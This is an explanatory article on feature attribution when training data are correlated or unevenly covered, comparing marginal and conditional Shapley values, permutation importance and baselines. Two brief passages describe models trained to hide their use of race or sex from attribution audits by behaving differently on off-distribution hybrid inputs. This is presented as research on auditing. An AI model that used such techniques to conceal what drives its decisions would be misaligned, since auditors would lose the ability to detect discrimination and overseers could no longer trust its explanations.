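# Attributing model behaviour to features when training inputs are unevenly distributed

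## Correlated variables and uneven training data

Feature attribution scores how much each variable contributed to a machine-learning model's output. If a bank's neural network rejects a loan application, an attribution method gives one score to the applicant's income, another to her existing debts, and so on for each entry on the form. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, distinguish local explanations, which cover a single prediction, from global ones, which describe a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. The variables are usually input features, such as pixels or table columns. Researchers also score internal features, which are neurons or directions in a network's activations that they take to represent some variable.

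Many attribution methods remove a feature and measure how much the output changes. Covert and colleagues counted 26 methods of this type. A trained network generally cannot run with an input missing, so these methods must replace the removed feature with something, and they differ in what they use. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

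When variables are correlated, it matters which one a model relies on. The standard example is photographs of horses in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 images for testing image classifiers. About one fifth of the horse pictures carry a source tag, which is text saying where the picture came from, and the tag is distinctive of horses. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared an older statistical classifier with a deep neural network on this collection. Both were accurate, but the older classifier relied mainly on the tag, while the neural network relied on the horse and rider. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures weakened the older classifier's decision a good deal and left the neural network's almost unchanged. Pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer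 from "car" to "horse".

ImageNet, the image collection on which many vision networks train, has a problem similar to the horse tags. Some of its pictures contain Chinese watermarks, which researchers had already connected with the class "carton". In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) pasted random strings of characters onto 998 images and ran them through 20 widely used networks. They found that classes such as "monitor", "broom" and "apron" also responded to Chinese characters. In GoogLeNet, up to 285 of the 1,000 output classes were sensitive to them.

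A watermark is an easy case, because it can be edited out of an image and the classifier run again. Most correlated variables cannot be separated so cleanly. Overwriting one column of a medical table is just as easy, but it can produce a record of a man who is 1.9 metres tall and weighs 30 kilograms. That record matches no real patient, and it is unclear how much can be learned from a model's output for it.

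Correlation can even make the wrong variables rank highest. In *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025) simulated 1,000 data points with five features, where the target was the sum of the first two plus random noise. They fitted a random forest (a large set of decision trees) and scored each feature by how much the trees' splits on it reduced the error. With independent features, the two that made up the target scored highest. When those two had a correlation of 0.5 with each other and 0.8 with each of the other three, the three irrelevant features scored highest, averaged over 1,000 runs. This happened because each irrelevant feature then had a correlation of about 0.92 with the sum of the two real ones, while each real one had a correlation of only about 0.87 with it. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims more generally that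 no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are collinear, that is, when they carry nearly the same information.

### A network that ignores one of its inputs

A much smaller example isolates the problem. It has 1,000 inputs with two features, each either 0 or 1. Both features are 0 in 400 inputs and 1 in another 400. In 100 inputs the first feature is 0 and the second is 1, and in the last 100 the first is 1 and the second is 0. The network outputs the first feature and ignores the second. The proportions and the function come from an example by Fröhlich and colleagues.

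We can group the inputs by the second feature and average the network's output in each group. When the second feature is 0, the group has 400 inputs with output 0 and 100 with output 1, so the mean is 100/500 = 0.2. When it is 1, the mean is 400/500 = 0.8. The second feature therefore appears to have a strong effect on the output, even though the network does not use it.

The network computes its function exactly, and each feature is balanced on its own, with a value of 0 in 500 inputs and 1 in the other 500. The gap between 0.2 and 0.8 comes entirely from the correlation of 0.6 between the features, which means that an input whose second feature is 1 usually has a first feature of 1 as well.

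The same correlation can also make a feature that matters look irrelevant. Fröhlich and colleagues keep the proportions but change the function, so that it outputs 0 for (0,0), −3 for (0,1), 5 for (1,0) and 2 for (1,1). Raising the second feature from 0 to 1 now lowers the output by 3, whatever the first feature is. Yet the mean output is 1 for both values of the second feature, because inputs with a high second feature tend to have a high first feature, which raises the mean enough to cancel the drop.

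### Three kinds of uneven coverage

Coverage is the number of training examples with each combination of values. "Imbalanced data" can mean at least three things, which cause different problems. The table shows the results of applying the network that outputs the first feature to three sets of 1,000 inputs.

| First feature, second feature | Rare value, independent features | Rare combinations | Empty cells |
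|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 450 | 400 | 500 |
| 0, 1 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 450 | 100 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 50 | 400 | 500 |
| Mean output when the second feature is 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Mean output when the second feature is 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |

**Rare values, independent variables.** Only one input in ten has a second feature of 1, but the first feature is evenly split between 0 and 1 in both groups. This imbalance makes an attribution noisier but doesn't bias it. In a new sample of this kind, the first feature's average would typically miss 0.5 by about 0.05 over the 100 rare inputs and by about 0.017 over the 900 common ones. A hundred times more data would shrink both errors tenfold.

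In the running example, some combinations of features are rarer than they would be if the features were independent. Independent features with the same totals would put 250 inputs in every cell. The result is confounding, in which one variable gets credit or blame for the effect of another. More data in the same proportions does not help, because a million inputs would still give 0.2 and 0.8, only more precisely.

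**Combinations that never occur.** Here, an empty cell is a combination with no training examples. When a cell is empty, it is impossible to tell from the data which variable matters. A network that outputs the first feature, one that outputs the second, and one that outputs 1 only when both features are 1 all produce the same outputs on the 1,000 inputs in the last column.

Real datasets tend to show more than one of these conditions, which is probably why the conditions get confused with one another. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sorts 12 datasets with a similar scheme, but it pairs an attribute with the class label, whereas the table above pairs two features. Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures on land and water backgrounds, has 4,795 training images, with 3,498 in its largest group and 56 in its smallest. The paper lists it under attribute imbalance, spurious correlation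 and class imbalance. NICO++, another image collection, has 62,657 training images, but its smallest group is empty.

Statisticians who estimate treatment effects call the requirement that the data contain the relevant combinations "positivity". In *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations*, Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026) distinguish structural violations from practical ones. A violation is structural if the data-generating process cannot produce a combination, and practical if it can but does so so rarely that the estimate depends on the shape of the fitted model. Koo and colleagues also point out that the data can cover each treatment well on its own while the combinations of treatments occupy a narrow region. Correlation makes that region narrower, so a small change to one variable is enough to leave it. In their pesticide application, five of the seven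 pesticide classes have a correlation above 0.8 with another class.

A cell can also be empty by chance. A combination with a true probability of one in a thousand will be missing from about 37% of samples of 1,000. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) distinguishes absence by chance, which more data would fix, from absence for structural reasons, which it would not. Without more data, the two look alike, and a model has to extrapolate in both cases. The distinction between empty and sparse cells is not sharp either. *Feasible Dose-Response Curves for Continuous Treatments Under Positivity Violations* (2025) describes near violations of positivity, where probabilities are very close to zero, which reduce precision and stability in much the same way as actual violations.

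In attribution, unlike in medicine, a researcher can observe the missing case. A doctor cannot see how a patient would have fared under a treatment that nobody like him received, but a researcher can feed a network the input (0,1) and read its output even if that input never occurred in training. The network therefore produces a number for the empty cell, though the training data give no reason for it to be one number rather than another.

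### Where the data distribution enters

Uneven coverage can affect an attribution at three separate points, and a correction at one of them need not do anything about the others.

Uneven data first has an effect during training. Suppose the label to predict equals the first feature. In the running example, a network that used the second feature instead would be wrong on 200 of the 1,000 inputs, so training would strongly favour the first. If each of the mixed cells held 5 inputs, the network would be wrong on only 10 of 1,000. If those cells were empty, it would make no errors, and which feature it ended up using would depend on things like its starting weights. Hinns and Martens (2025) offer some evidence from real pictures in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*. They trained one classifier on photographs of actions that nearly always came with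 the same scenery, such as climbing with rock walls, and another of the same architecture on a mixture with more varied scenery. The second gave more importance to the person in all three of the classes they compared. They also cropped and flipped images for the second classifier, so the change in scenery may not fully explain the difference.

The data distribution also affects attributions through the replacement values that a method puts in place of a removed feature. Methods commonly draw these values from a background dataset after training, so an explanation can change while the network stays the same. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports two explanations of one loan refusal, both produced with the same trained model. The first ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three features, while the second ranked savings,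 checking account status and credit history there. Retraining the model generally changed the explanations more when the dataset was small, and rerunning the explainer changed them more when it was large. Some of the explainer's variation came from the software's random sampling of feature sets rather than from the background data, and the researchers could not fully control that sampling.

That experiment concerns chance variation between samples from one distribution. Hwang and colleagues treat a change to the background distribution itself as a change to the target quantity, so two methods with different backgrounds may both be accurate and still disagree.

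Finally, researchers summarise the results by averaging scores over many inputs, or by adding up responses and dividing by the number of examples in each bin. Suppose a watermark scores 10 on the 20 pictures out of 100 that carry it, and a horse's mane scores 4 on all 100. Averaged over the pictures where each appears, the watermark scores 10 and the mane 4. Averaged over all the pictures, with a zero wherever the watermark is absent, the watermark scores 2 and the mane still scores 4. Hinns and Martens define both kinds of average for image segments, and warn that including the zeros is likely to rank more frequent segments higher. Both averages are valid, but the first measures how strongly the classifier responds to a watermark when there is one, and the second measures how much watermarks contribute over the whole collection.

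In the running example, the distribution affects the result only at this last point. The network is exactly right, and no method replaced any values. The 0.2 and 0.8 come from the grouping and averaging alone, and are already divided by the number of inputs in each group.

### The Shapley value and the three positions

Much of the argument about correlated features concerns the Shapley value, a rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Lundberg and Lee popularised it in machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP. In SHAP, the players are the features and the winnings are the model's output. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the model's expected output when that feature is revealed, averaged over all possible orders of revealing the features one at a time.

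As a formula, in the form that Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, give it:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

*N* is the set of all *n* features, and *S* runs over every set that leaves out feature *i*. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. The value function *v*(*S*) stands for the model's output when only the features in *S* are present. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, so most software estimates the sum by sampling.

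The formula does not define *v*, because it does not settle what it means for a feature to be absent. Boetius and colleagues call this a central question, and for Sarpong and Commey it is often the most consequential modelling choice in the whole procedure. The running example shows where it bites. Take the input (1,1), and let the value with no features present be the mean output over the 1,000 inputs, 0.5. With two features the formula for the second one becomes

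$$\phi_2=\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{2\})-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})\bigr]$$

The network's output does not depend on the second feature, so it is 1 whenever the first feature is present. The second bracket is therefore 1 − 1 = 0, which leaves the second feature with a score of ½(*v*({2}) − 0.5). The two scores must add up to 0.5, the difference between the output and the mean, so raising the second feature's score lowers the first's by the same amount. The disagreement is only about *v*({2}), the expected output when all one knows is that the second feature is 1.

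Researchers have taken three positions on what to do about it:

- Break the correlation when explaining: marginal attribution fills the absent features with values drawn without regard to the feature held fixed, and *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of widely used SHAP software do this by default.
- Stay close to the data: conditional attribution fills them with values that occur together with the feature held fixed, which gives the same answer as the marginal kind when the features are independent and in general a different one when they are not.
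- Correct for the sampling: inverse-probability weights count rare combinations more and common ones less, in training or in the analysis afterwards, so that the variables become independent in the weighted data.

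## The case for breaking the correlation when explaining

The best argument for marginal attribution is that it never assigns credit to a feature the network doesn't use. In the running example, the second feature scores zero, however closely it is correlated with the first, because marginal attribution sets the disputed value, *v*({2}), to 0.5, the same as the mean output with no features known.

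The method gets there by substitution. To value a set of features *S* for an input *x*, it keeps the values that *x* has for the features in *S*, takes the rest from some other input *z*, and runs the network on the hybrid. It repeats this for many different *z* and averages the outputs. Boetius and colleagues, who call this the standard choice, write it as

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}}\bigl[f(x_S;\,z_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

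Here $\bar S$ is the set of features outside *S*, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the background distribution, usually a sample of the training data. The table shows this calculation for the input (1,1), with all 1,000 inputs as background. The four middle columns give the number of hybrids of each kind.

| Features held at 1 | (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,1) | Mean output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 | 0.5 |
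| First | 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1 |

The first feature's Shapley value is ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5, and the second's is ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.

### Setting an input is an intervention

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend breaking the correlation with an argument from causal inference. Suppose a hidden factor makes three variables rise and fall together, and all three affect some outcome. Observing a high value of the first makes high values of the other two likely, so the outcome shifts partly because of them. Setting the first variable by hand leaves the other two unchanged, so any shift in the outcome comes from the first. The computer scientist Judea Pearl marks this second case with a "do" operator.

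To apply this to an algorithm, Janzing and colleagues separate the real properties of an object from the numbers that somebody feeds into the program. A loan applicant's actual income may depend on her debts, or her debts on her income, in ways nobody fully understands. The income field on the form is much simpler. It affects the bank's network only through the network's own computation, and an analyst can overwrite it without touching the debt field. The other fields then keep their usual distribution, so

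$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

where *Y* is the algorithm's output. The right-hand side is the marginal value function. To compute it, an analyst needs no theory of how income and debt cause each other in the world. The substitution also cuts less than one might think: it breaks the link between the fixed features and the others, but the others stay correlated among themselves, because each hybrid takes all its replacement values from the same *z*.

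The original SHAP paper defined the value function with conditional expectations and approximated them with marginal ones, which is exact if the features are independent. Janzing and colleagues think the marginal expectations are the right quantity. They wrote partly to discourage other researchers from replacing them with better estimates of the conditional ones.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) recommend marginal attribution when the aim is to explain one particular model, but prefer conditional attribution for some scientific uses, such as finding genes that affect a drug response. Their argument for being "true to the model" rests on a requirement called Dummy, under which a feature must score zero if changing it never changes the output, whatever the other features are. They illustrate this with a linear model that predicted death within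 five years, using health-survey records of 25,535 people. The model used age, income ratio, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Marginal attribution gave body mass index a score of zero, while conditional attribution gave it some importance because it correlates with features the model uses.

They also ran a test on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values, and reset up to ten features to their averages, one at a time in ranked order. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

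This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the marginal ranking was bound to win. For a linear model, a feature's marginal Shapley value is its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is exactly how far the log odds move when an applicant resets that feature to the mean. Janzing and colleagues' experiments have the same limitation, because they took the same product as the correct answer for linear functions of three and ten correlated features and for linear models fitted to smartphone motion data. Linear models also have the same slope everywhere, so neither set of tests could show how a flexible network behaves on feature combinations absent from its training data.

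### Partial dependence and permutation importance

Machine-learning researchers were already substituting values in this way in 2001. Jerome Friedman proposed partial dependence, the average prediction when an analyst sets one feature to the same value in every input:

$$PD_j(a)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f\bigl(x_i\text{ with feature }j\text{ set to }a\bigr)$$

In the running example, the second feature's partial dependence is 0.5 at both 0 and 1, whereas grouping the same inputs gave 0.2 and 0.8. In the other example, where the outputs were 0, −3, 5 and 2, grouping hid the second feature's effect because both group means were 1. Partial dependence recovers the true drop of 3, since the mean output is 2.5 when the second feature is set to 0 everywhere and −0.5 when it is set to 1.

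Leo Breiman's permutation importance, from the same year, measures how much worse a model predicts after someone shuffles one column of the data:

$$\nu_j=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[L\bigl(y_i,f(x_i^{\pi,j})\bigr)-L\bigl(y_i,f(x_i)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

*L* is the loss, and $x_i^{\pi,j}$ is input *i* with a shuffled value of feature *j*. In the running example, suppose the label equals the first feature and the loss is squared error. Shuffling the second column does not change the loss, but shuffling the first makes the network wrong on half the inputs on average, so the first feature has an importance of 0.5.

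Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that, with squared error and a model that predicts perfectly, this score is zero if and only if the model does not depend on the feature. Shapley values guarantee only that an ignored feature scores zero. A feature that a linear model uses heavily also scores zero if its value happens to equal the mean.

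### Queries outside the training data

The table of hybrids shows the main objection to marginal attribution. When the second feature is fixed at 1, 500 of the 1,000 queries go to (0,1), which accounts for only 100 of the training inputs. If the mixed cells were empty, half the queries would go to a combination that training never covered. In the example that Janzing and colleagues use for an ignored feature, the two features are always equal, so both mixed cells are empty. They know what the function returns at (0,1) because they defined it, but the training data would barely constrain a trained network's output there.

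If a dataset has columns for sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) argue that permutation importance and partial dependence are misleading because they make the model extrapolate to such cases.

To measure the damage, they simulated an outcome from ten features, each uniform between 0 and 1:

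$$y=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5+0\,x_6+0.5\,x_7+0.8\,x_8+1.2\,x_9+1.5\,x_{10}+\varepsilon$$

The noise ε had a standard deviation of 0.1. In each of 50 repetitions, Hooker and Mentch drew 2,000 data points and fitted a linear model, a random forest and a neural network with 20 hidden units. They then averaged the results. With independent features, all three models ranked the features correctly. When the first two features were given a correlation of 0.9, the linear model's ranking stayed the same, but the forest and the neural network ranked those two above the third, fourth and fifth, which have the same coefficient as the first two, and often above the ninth, which has a larger one.

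More data only partly corrected the inflated ranks. In a variant where the first two features had a coefficient of 0.8, larger samples removed the inflation if the correlation was weak. If it was strong, their rank, counted from the least important feature, fell as the sample grew from 100 to 5,000 but never dropped below 5, whereas the coefficients alone would put it at 4.

The error came from how flexible models fill in regions without data, not from shuffling itself. Hooker and Mentch prove that for a linear model fitted by least squares, permutation importance depends only on a feature's coefficient and variance, whatever the correlations. They also fitted forests to 200 points with a simpler outcome, which depended on one feature but not on a second, correlated one. Where there was data, the forests' predictions varied with the first feature, as they should, but in the empty corners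 they varied with both. A decision tree predicts the average of the training points that share a box with the query, and a box that reaches into an empty corner can draw its points from either end of the data, depending on which feature the tree split on. The forests therefore did use the irrelevant feature, but mainly where there was no data. Neural networks failed differently. When 100 of them were trained on data from the same source, their predictions disagreed more the farther the query was from the data.

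Borgonovo and colleagues reran the ten-feature test and got less alarming results for neural networks. At a correlation of 0.9, the shuffled importance of the first two features rose for the random forest, as before. For the neural network, which explained about 99% of the variance in new data, it stayed close to its value for independent features. They count this as an error because their "ground truth" is a conditional quantity, which falls from 0.167 to 0.033 for those two features when the correlation is introduced. By the marginal standard, 0.167 is still correct, because shuffling gives that value with the true function. So their networks seem to have extrapolated well, at least when the true function is linear. The two groups used different software and training settings, and their differing results suggest that the size of the problem depends on the particular network.

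The most striking failure that Borgonovo and colleagues found involves a much simpler model, a linear regression with interaction terms, fitted to 506 records of Boston housing. For a house that the model valued at 6.0, compared with an average of about 22.5, SHAP gave the tax-rate feature a score of 448. Since all the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, the other features together must have scored roughly −465. The model predicted values near −1,000 for some of the hybrids used to compute these scores. It was accurate on real test data, with an R² of about 0.92, but this did not prevent the extreme scores. Borgonovo and colleagues judged the overall effect low for a neural network and a random forest on the same data, but the network's importance for RAD, an index of highway access, was about 300% higher with free shuffling than with a method that kept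 the shuffled values close to the data.

### Missingness bias

Substitution is harder with images and text, because a patch from one photograph rarely fits into another. Many methods instead cover the part they remove with a constant, such as a black square. This can shift predictions in one direction even when the covered part was irrelevant, an effect known as missingness bias. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a vision network that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan. When they black out irrelevant parts of the scan and leave the tumour visible, the network's answer changes to "healthy".

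They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and on clean inputs. If $q_c$ is the share of masked inputs that the model assigns to class *c*, and $p_c$ the share of clean ones, the bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of shares:

$$\sum_c q_c\log\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

Suppose a model classifies half of the clean scans as healthy and 90% of the masked ones. With natural logarithms, the bias is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37. The measure captures only changes in the overall share of each prediction. If masking changed as many predictions from tumour to healthy as from healthy to tumour, the bias would be zero, although the attributions could be badly wrong.

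Their correction, MCal, leaves the network's weights unchanged and adds a linear layer that maps the network's raw class scores *z* to *Wz* + *b*. For two classes, this layer has six parameters. Sridhar and colleagues train a separate layer for each fraction of masked features, so that the corrected prediction on a masked input matches the network's own prediction on the clean one. The bias fell from 0.170 to 0.0088 on one of their three medical image collections, and from 0.102 to about 0.00002 on one of three tabular datasets. Retraining the whole network on masked inputs, which takes much more computation, left a bias of 0.00067 on the brain scans.

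A fix this small suggests that much of the bias is a simple skew in the outputs, as Sridhar and colleagues argue. But MCal changes the model being explained. The attributions describe the network plus the new layer, so they apply to the system in use only if its operators also deploy the layer. The training target is also debatable, because it is the clean prediction even when the mask covers the tumour, and in that case the prediction ought to change.

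These numbers come from replacing features with black patches, placeholder words or column means. They don't measure the shift from using values drawn from real inputs, which look normal at least when each feature is viewed separately.

### Baselines and background data

Integrated gradients, a popular attribution method for neural networks, seems to avoid the question of what to put in place of a missing feature. It needs a reference input *x*′, called the baseline, and adds up the network's sensitivity to each feature along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

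$$(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The baseline amounts to a background dataset with one member. Suppose the network in the running example also outputs the first feature's value when it is between 0 and 1. For the input (1,1), the baseline (0,0) gives the two features scores of 1 and 0. The baseline (1,0) gives both features 0, because the first feature does not differ from its baseline value. If we use each of the 1,000 inputs as the baseline in turn and average the scores, we get 0.5 and 0, the same as the marginal Shapley values.

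Integrated gradients therefore shares the main strength of marginal attribution: a feature the network ignores scores zero because its gradient is zero everywhere. But a feature that the network uses can also score zero if it matches the baseline. This happens often with images, where the usual baseline is all black. Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2024), in *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*, show that the method misses dark parts of objects, such as the hull of a boat. Other baselines have different problems. A blurred baseline did poorly on blurred photographs, and a noisy one gave very different scores to neighbouring pixels of the same object.

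The path from the baseline to the image can also be a problem. If the baseline lacked the relevant features, the network's confidence should rise steadily along this path. Choi and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, where 1 means that confidence always rises. Standard integrated gradients scored 0.69 for ResNet-18 and 0.28 for EfficientNetV2-S, two common image classifiers. Their alternative, which computes a separate baseline for each image, scored 0.97 and 0.95. It adjusts a copy of the network to partly unlearn the image, then searches for a small change to the image that makes the original network respond as the adjusted copy does. The method builds the baseline to lower the network's confidence, so its high scores are partly by design. The user also still has to choose how far the baseline may lie from the image.

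No baseline can be neutral, because a contribution is always relative to some alternative. Janzing and colleagues say that it makes sense to ask how far a feature is responsible for an output only after specifying what the input should be instead. In SHAP, the background data supplies the alternative. If the background in the running example held only inputs whose first feature is 1, the mean output would be 1 and the first feature would score 0 at (1,1), although it alone determines the output. Similarly, the explanation for a refused applicant would differ depending on whether the comparison was with all applicants or only those the bank accepted.

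### When behaviour off the data matters

A defender of marginal attribution can answer the extrapolation objection by saying that an attribution is accurate if it reflects how the network behaves, even where that behaviour is odd, as at (0,1). The forests in Hooker and Mentch's two-feature simulation responded to the irrelevant feature in the empty corners, so a positive score for that feature described the forests correctly and was wrong only as a description of the process that generated the data.

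The objection also doesn't undermine the original argument for marginal attribution. A feature that doesn't affect the network's output scores zero on every hybrid, realistic or not, so extrapolation can distort only the scores of features that do affect it for some inputs.

Breaking the correlation makes sense for anyone who expects unusual combinations of feature values. An engineer may want to know what happens when one sensor fails and the others keep working, or how a model will perform on a population in which two variables are no longer correlated. Someone checking whether a model ever depends on a forbidden column also has good reason to try unusual inputs.

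It works less well for the refused loan applicant. The test by Chen and colleagues changes one field and leaves the rest alone, but if she pays off a debt, her savings and credit record will probably change too. To predict the bank's next answer, she needs to know how those things change together in the world, and the causal argument was designed to avoid relying on that knowledge.

The reply also fails when we want to know which features drive a model's decisions on the inputs it actually receives. The tax-rate score of 448 is a correct average of what the housing model does on the hybrids, but a homeowner can learn almost nothing from it about a valuation of 6.0. A ranking of features also doesn't show which of them would be enough on their own. García-Velo, Puebla and colleagues (2026), in *Low resource entanglement classification from neural network interpretability*, used Shapley values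 to decide which measurements of a quantum system a classifier could do without. When the measurements were highly redundant, the ranking could miss the smallest sufficient set.

Audits for discrimination are perhaps the worst case. Sridhar and colleagues cite research on deceptive models that exploit the unusual inputs in explanation methods to hide their use of race or gender. Such a model can discriminate on real applications but not on hybrids. Marginal attribution averages mostly over the hybrids, so it could give race a low score even when the model uses race to reject real people.

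## The case for staying close to the data

Conditional attribution avoids hybrids by querying the network only on inputs like those in its training data. Its defenders argue that no explanation should rely on the network's output for other inputs, because that output is unreliable. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) call the marginal approach a "garbage-in-garbage-out" problem, since training does not control what a network does with unrealistic inputs.

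The two approaches differ only in the value function. For a set of known features *S*, the conditional version is

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

The original SHAP paper defines the value of a set of known features as the model's average output over inputs that share those features' values. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) used this definition and set out to estimate it without assuming that the features are independent. They believed they were the first to do so for explanations of single predictions.

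We don't need to estimate anything in the running example, because we can count the matching inputs. For the input (1,1), the table shows which of the 1,000 inputs enter each average.

| Features known to be 1 | (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,1) | Mean output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 | 0.5 |
| First | 0 | 0 | 100 | 400 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 100 | 0 | 400 | 0.8 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 400 | 1 |

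The first feature's Shapley value is ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.8) = 0.35, and the second's is ½(0.8 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.15. Marginal attribution gave them 0.5 and 0. The second feature now gets 30% of the credit, even though the network's output doesn't depend on it.

### Why defenders accept the 0.15

Someone who learns only that the second feature is 1 should raise their guess of the output from 0.5 to 0.8. In that sense the second feature carries information about the output, and the 0.15 measures how much. Frye and colleagues describe conditional Shapley values as measuring a model's dependence on the information in a feature, rather than its algebraic dependence on the feature.

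Defenders of conditional attribution also argue that algebraic dependence is a poor guide when features are tightly linked. Suppose the inputs (0,1) and (1,0) never occur. Then a network that outputs the first feature, one that outputs the second, and one that outputs 1 only when both are 1 all behave identically on the data. Conditional attribution gives both features 0.25 at (1,1) for all three networks. Marginal attribution gives 0.5 and 0 for the first network, 0 and 0.5 for the second, and 0.25 each for the third. The marginal values differ only because the networks respond differently to the two inputs that never occur.

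In larger models too, if the features always satisfy some equation, anyone can add a multiple of that equation to the model's formula without changing its predictions on real data. Conditional explanations stay the same after this change, but marginal ones generally don't.

Frye and colleagues used this to hide a network's dependence on sex. They trained a network on census records of about 49,000 people to predict from 13 features whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when sex alone changed. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of the data and was just as accurate. Its marginal score for sex was zero, but its conditional scores, including the one for sex, were similar to the original network's.

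If a model outputs the true probability of the label given all the features, the conditional value of any subset of them is the true probability of the label given that subset alone. The scores then describe which features predict the label. Frye and colleagues checked this with a random forest that predicted LSD use from whether people had used ten other drugs. They fitted a separate forest to each of the 1,024 subsets of features and computed how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results agreed with the conditional scores of the original forest.

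Their other main test was outlier detection, with 10,000 simulated points and 20 features. In 99% of the points, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the rest, the first five features clustered around the opposite value. An isolation forest, a common type of outlier detector, separated the two groups perfectly. A correct explanation of an outlier should give its five largest scores to the five deviant features. About a quarter of the marginal explanations failed to do this with very little noise, and two thirds failed at the highest noise level. The conditional explanations failed far less often.

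Marginal attribution failed because it compared each outlier with other outliers that it had created. Frye and colleagues instead blame uncontrolled behaviour away from the data, but that doesn't seem quite right here. A hybrid that mixes readings of 0 with readings of 1 is an outlier by the rule that generated the data, so the forest was correct to flag it. The failure still supports the conditional approach, but it would occur even with a detector that extrapolated perfectly.

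### Why critics do not

At the input (0,1), the network outputs 0, and conditional attribution gives the first feature −0.65 and the second +0.15. Critics object that the second score describes the data and not the network. An engineer who took it as a property of the network would expect changing the second feature to change the output, but it would not.

The score also depends on how the data were sampled. For two balanced binary features with correlation *r*, the second feature's score at (1,1) is *r*/4 and the first's is 0.5 − *r*/4. Collecting more cases where the two features differ would lower the second feature's score even if the network stayed the same. Adding an exact copy of the first feature (*r* = 1) cuts the first feature's score from 0.5 to 0.25, although the network doesn't use the copy.

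*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* shows the same difference with continuous data. The function was 2*x*₁ + *x*₃, and the unused second feature had a correlation of 0.8 with the first. The paper measures a feature's importance by how much of the output variance it explains, averaged over the orders in which one could reveal the features. The second feature's true importance is 1.28 under the conditional definition and 0 under the marginal one, while the first feature's is 2.72 and 4, respectively. The unused feature's estimated conditional importance was statistically significant in all 60 simulated datasets of 500 points each.

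In the census test, the marginal score of zero for sex was correct, because the penalty had trained the network to ignore that column. The network's decisions still correlated with sex, presumably through other columns. Conditional attribution detects this correlation, but it would give sex a non-zero score for nearly any model whose average predictions differ between men and women, whatever the reason. An auditor worried about unequal outcomes will want the conditional score. If the law forbids using a particular column, she also needs the marginal score or a direct test of how changing that column affects the predictions.

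### Finding inputs that match

The main practical difficulty with the conditional approach is finding enough inputs that match the known features. Ten balanced, independent binary features give 1,024 combinations, so a dataset of 1,000 inputs has about one per combination. If the features are continuous, there may be no exact match for even one of them.

Uneven coverage makes this worse. In the running example, the value 0.8 is estimated from the 500 inputs whose second feature is 1, and in a new sample it would typically be off by about 0.018. If only ten inputs had a second feature of 1, it would typically be off by about 0.13. Marginal attribution would still use all 1,000 inputs, because it overwrites the second feature in each one. The conditional approach avoids running the network on rare combinations, but it has to estimate from the data which feature values usually occur together.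 People often want explanations of unusual inputs, which have the fewest matches in the data.

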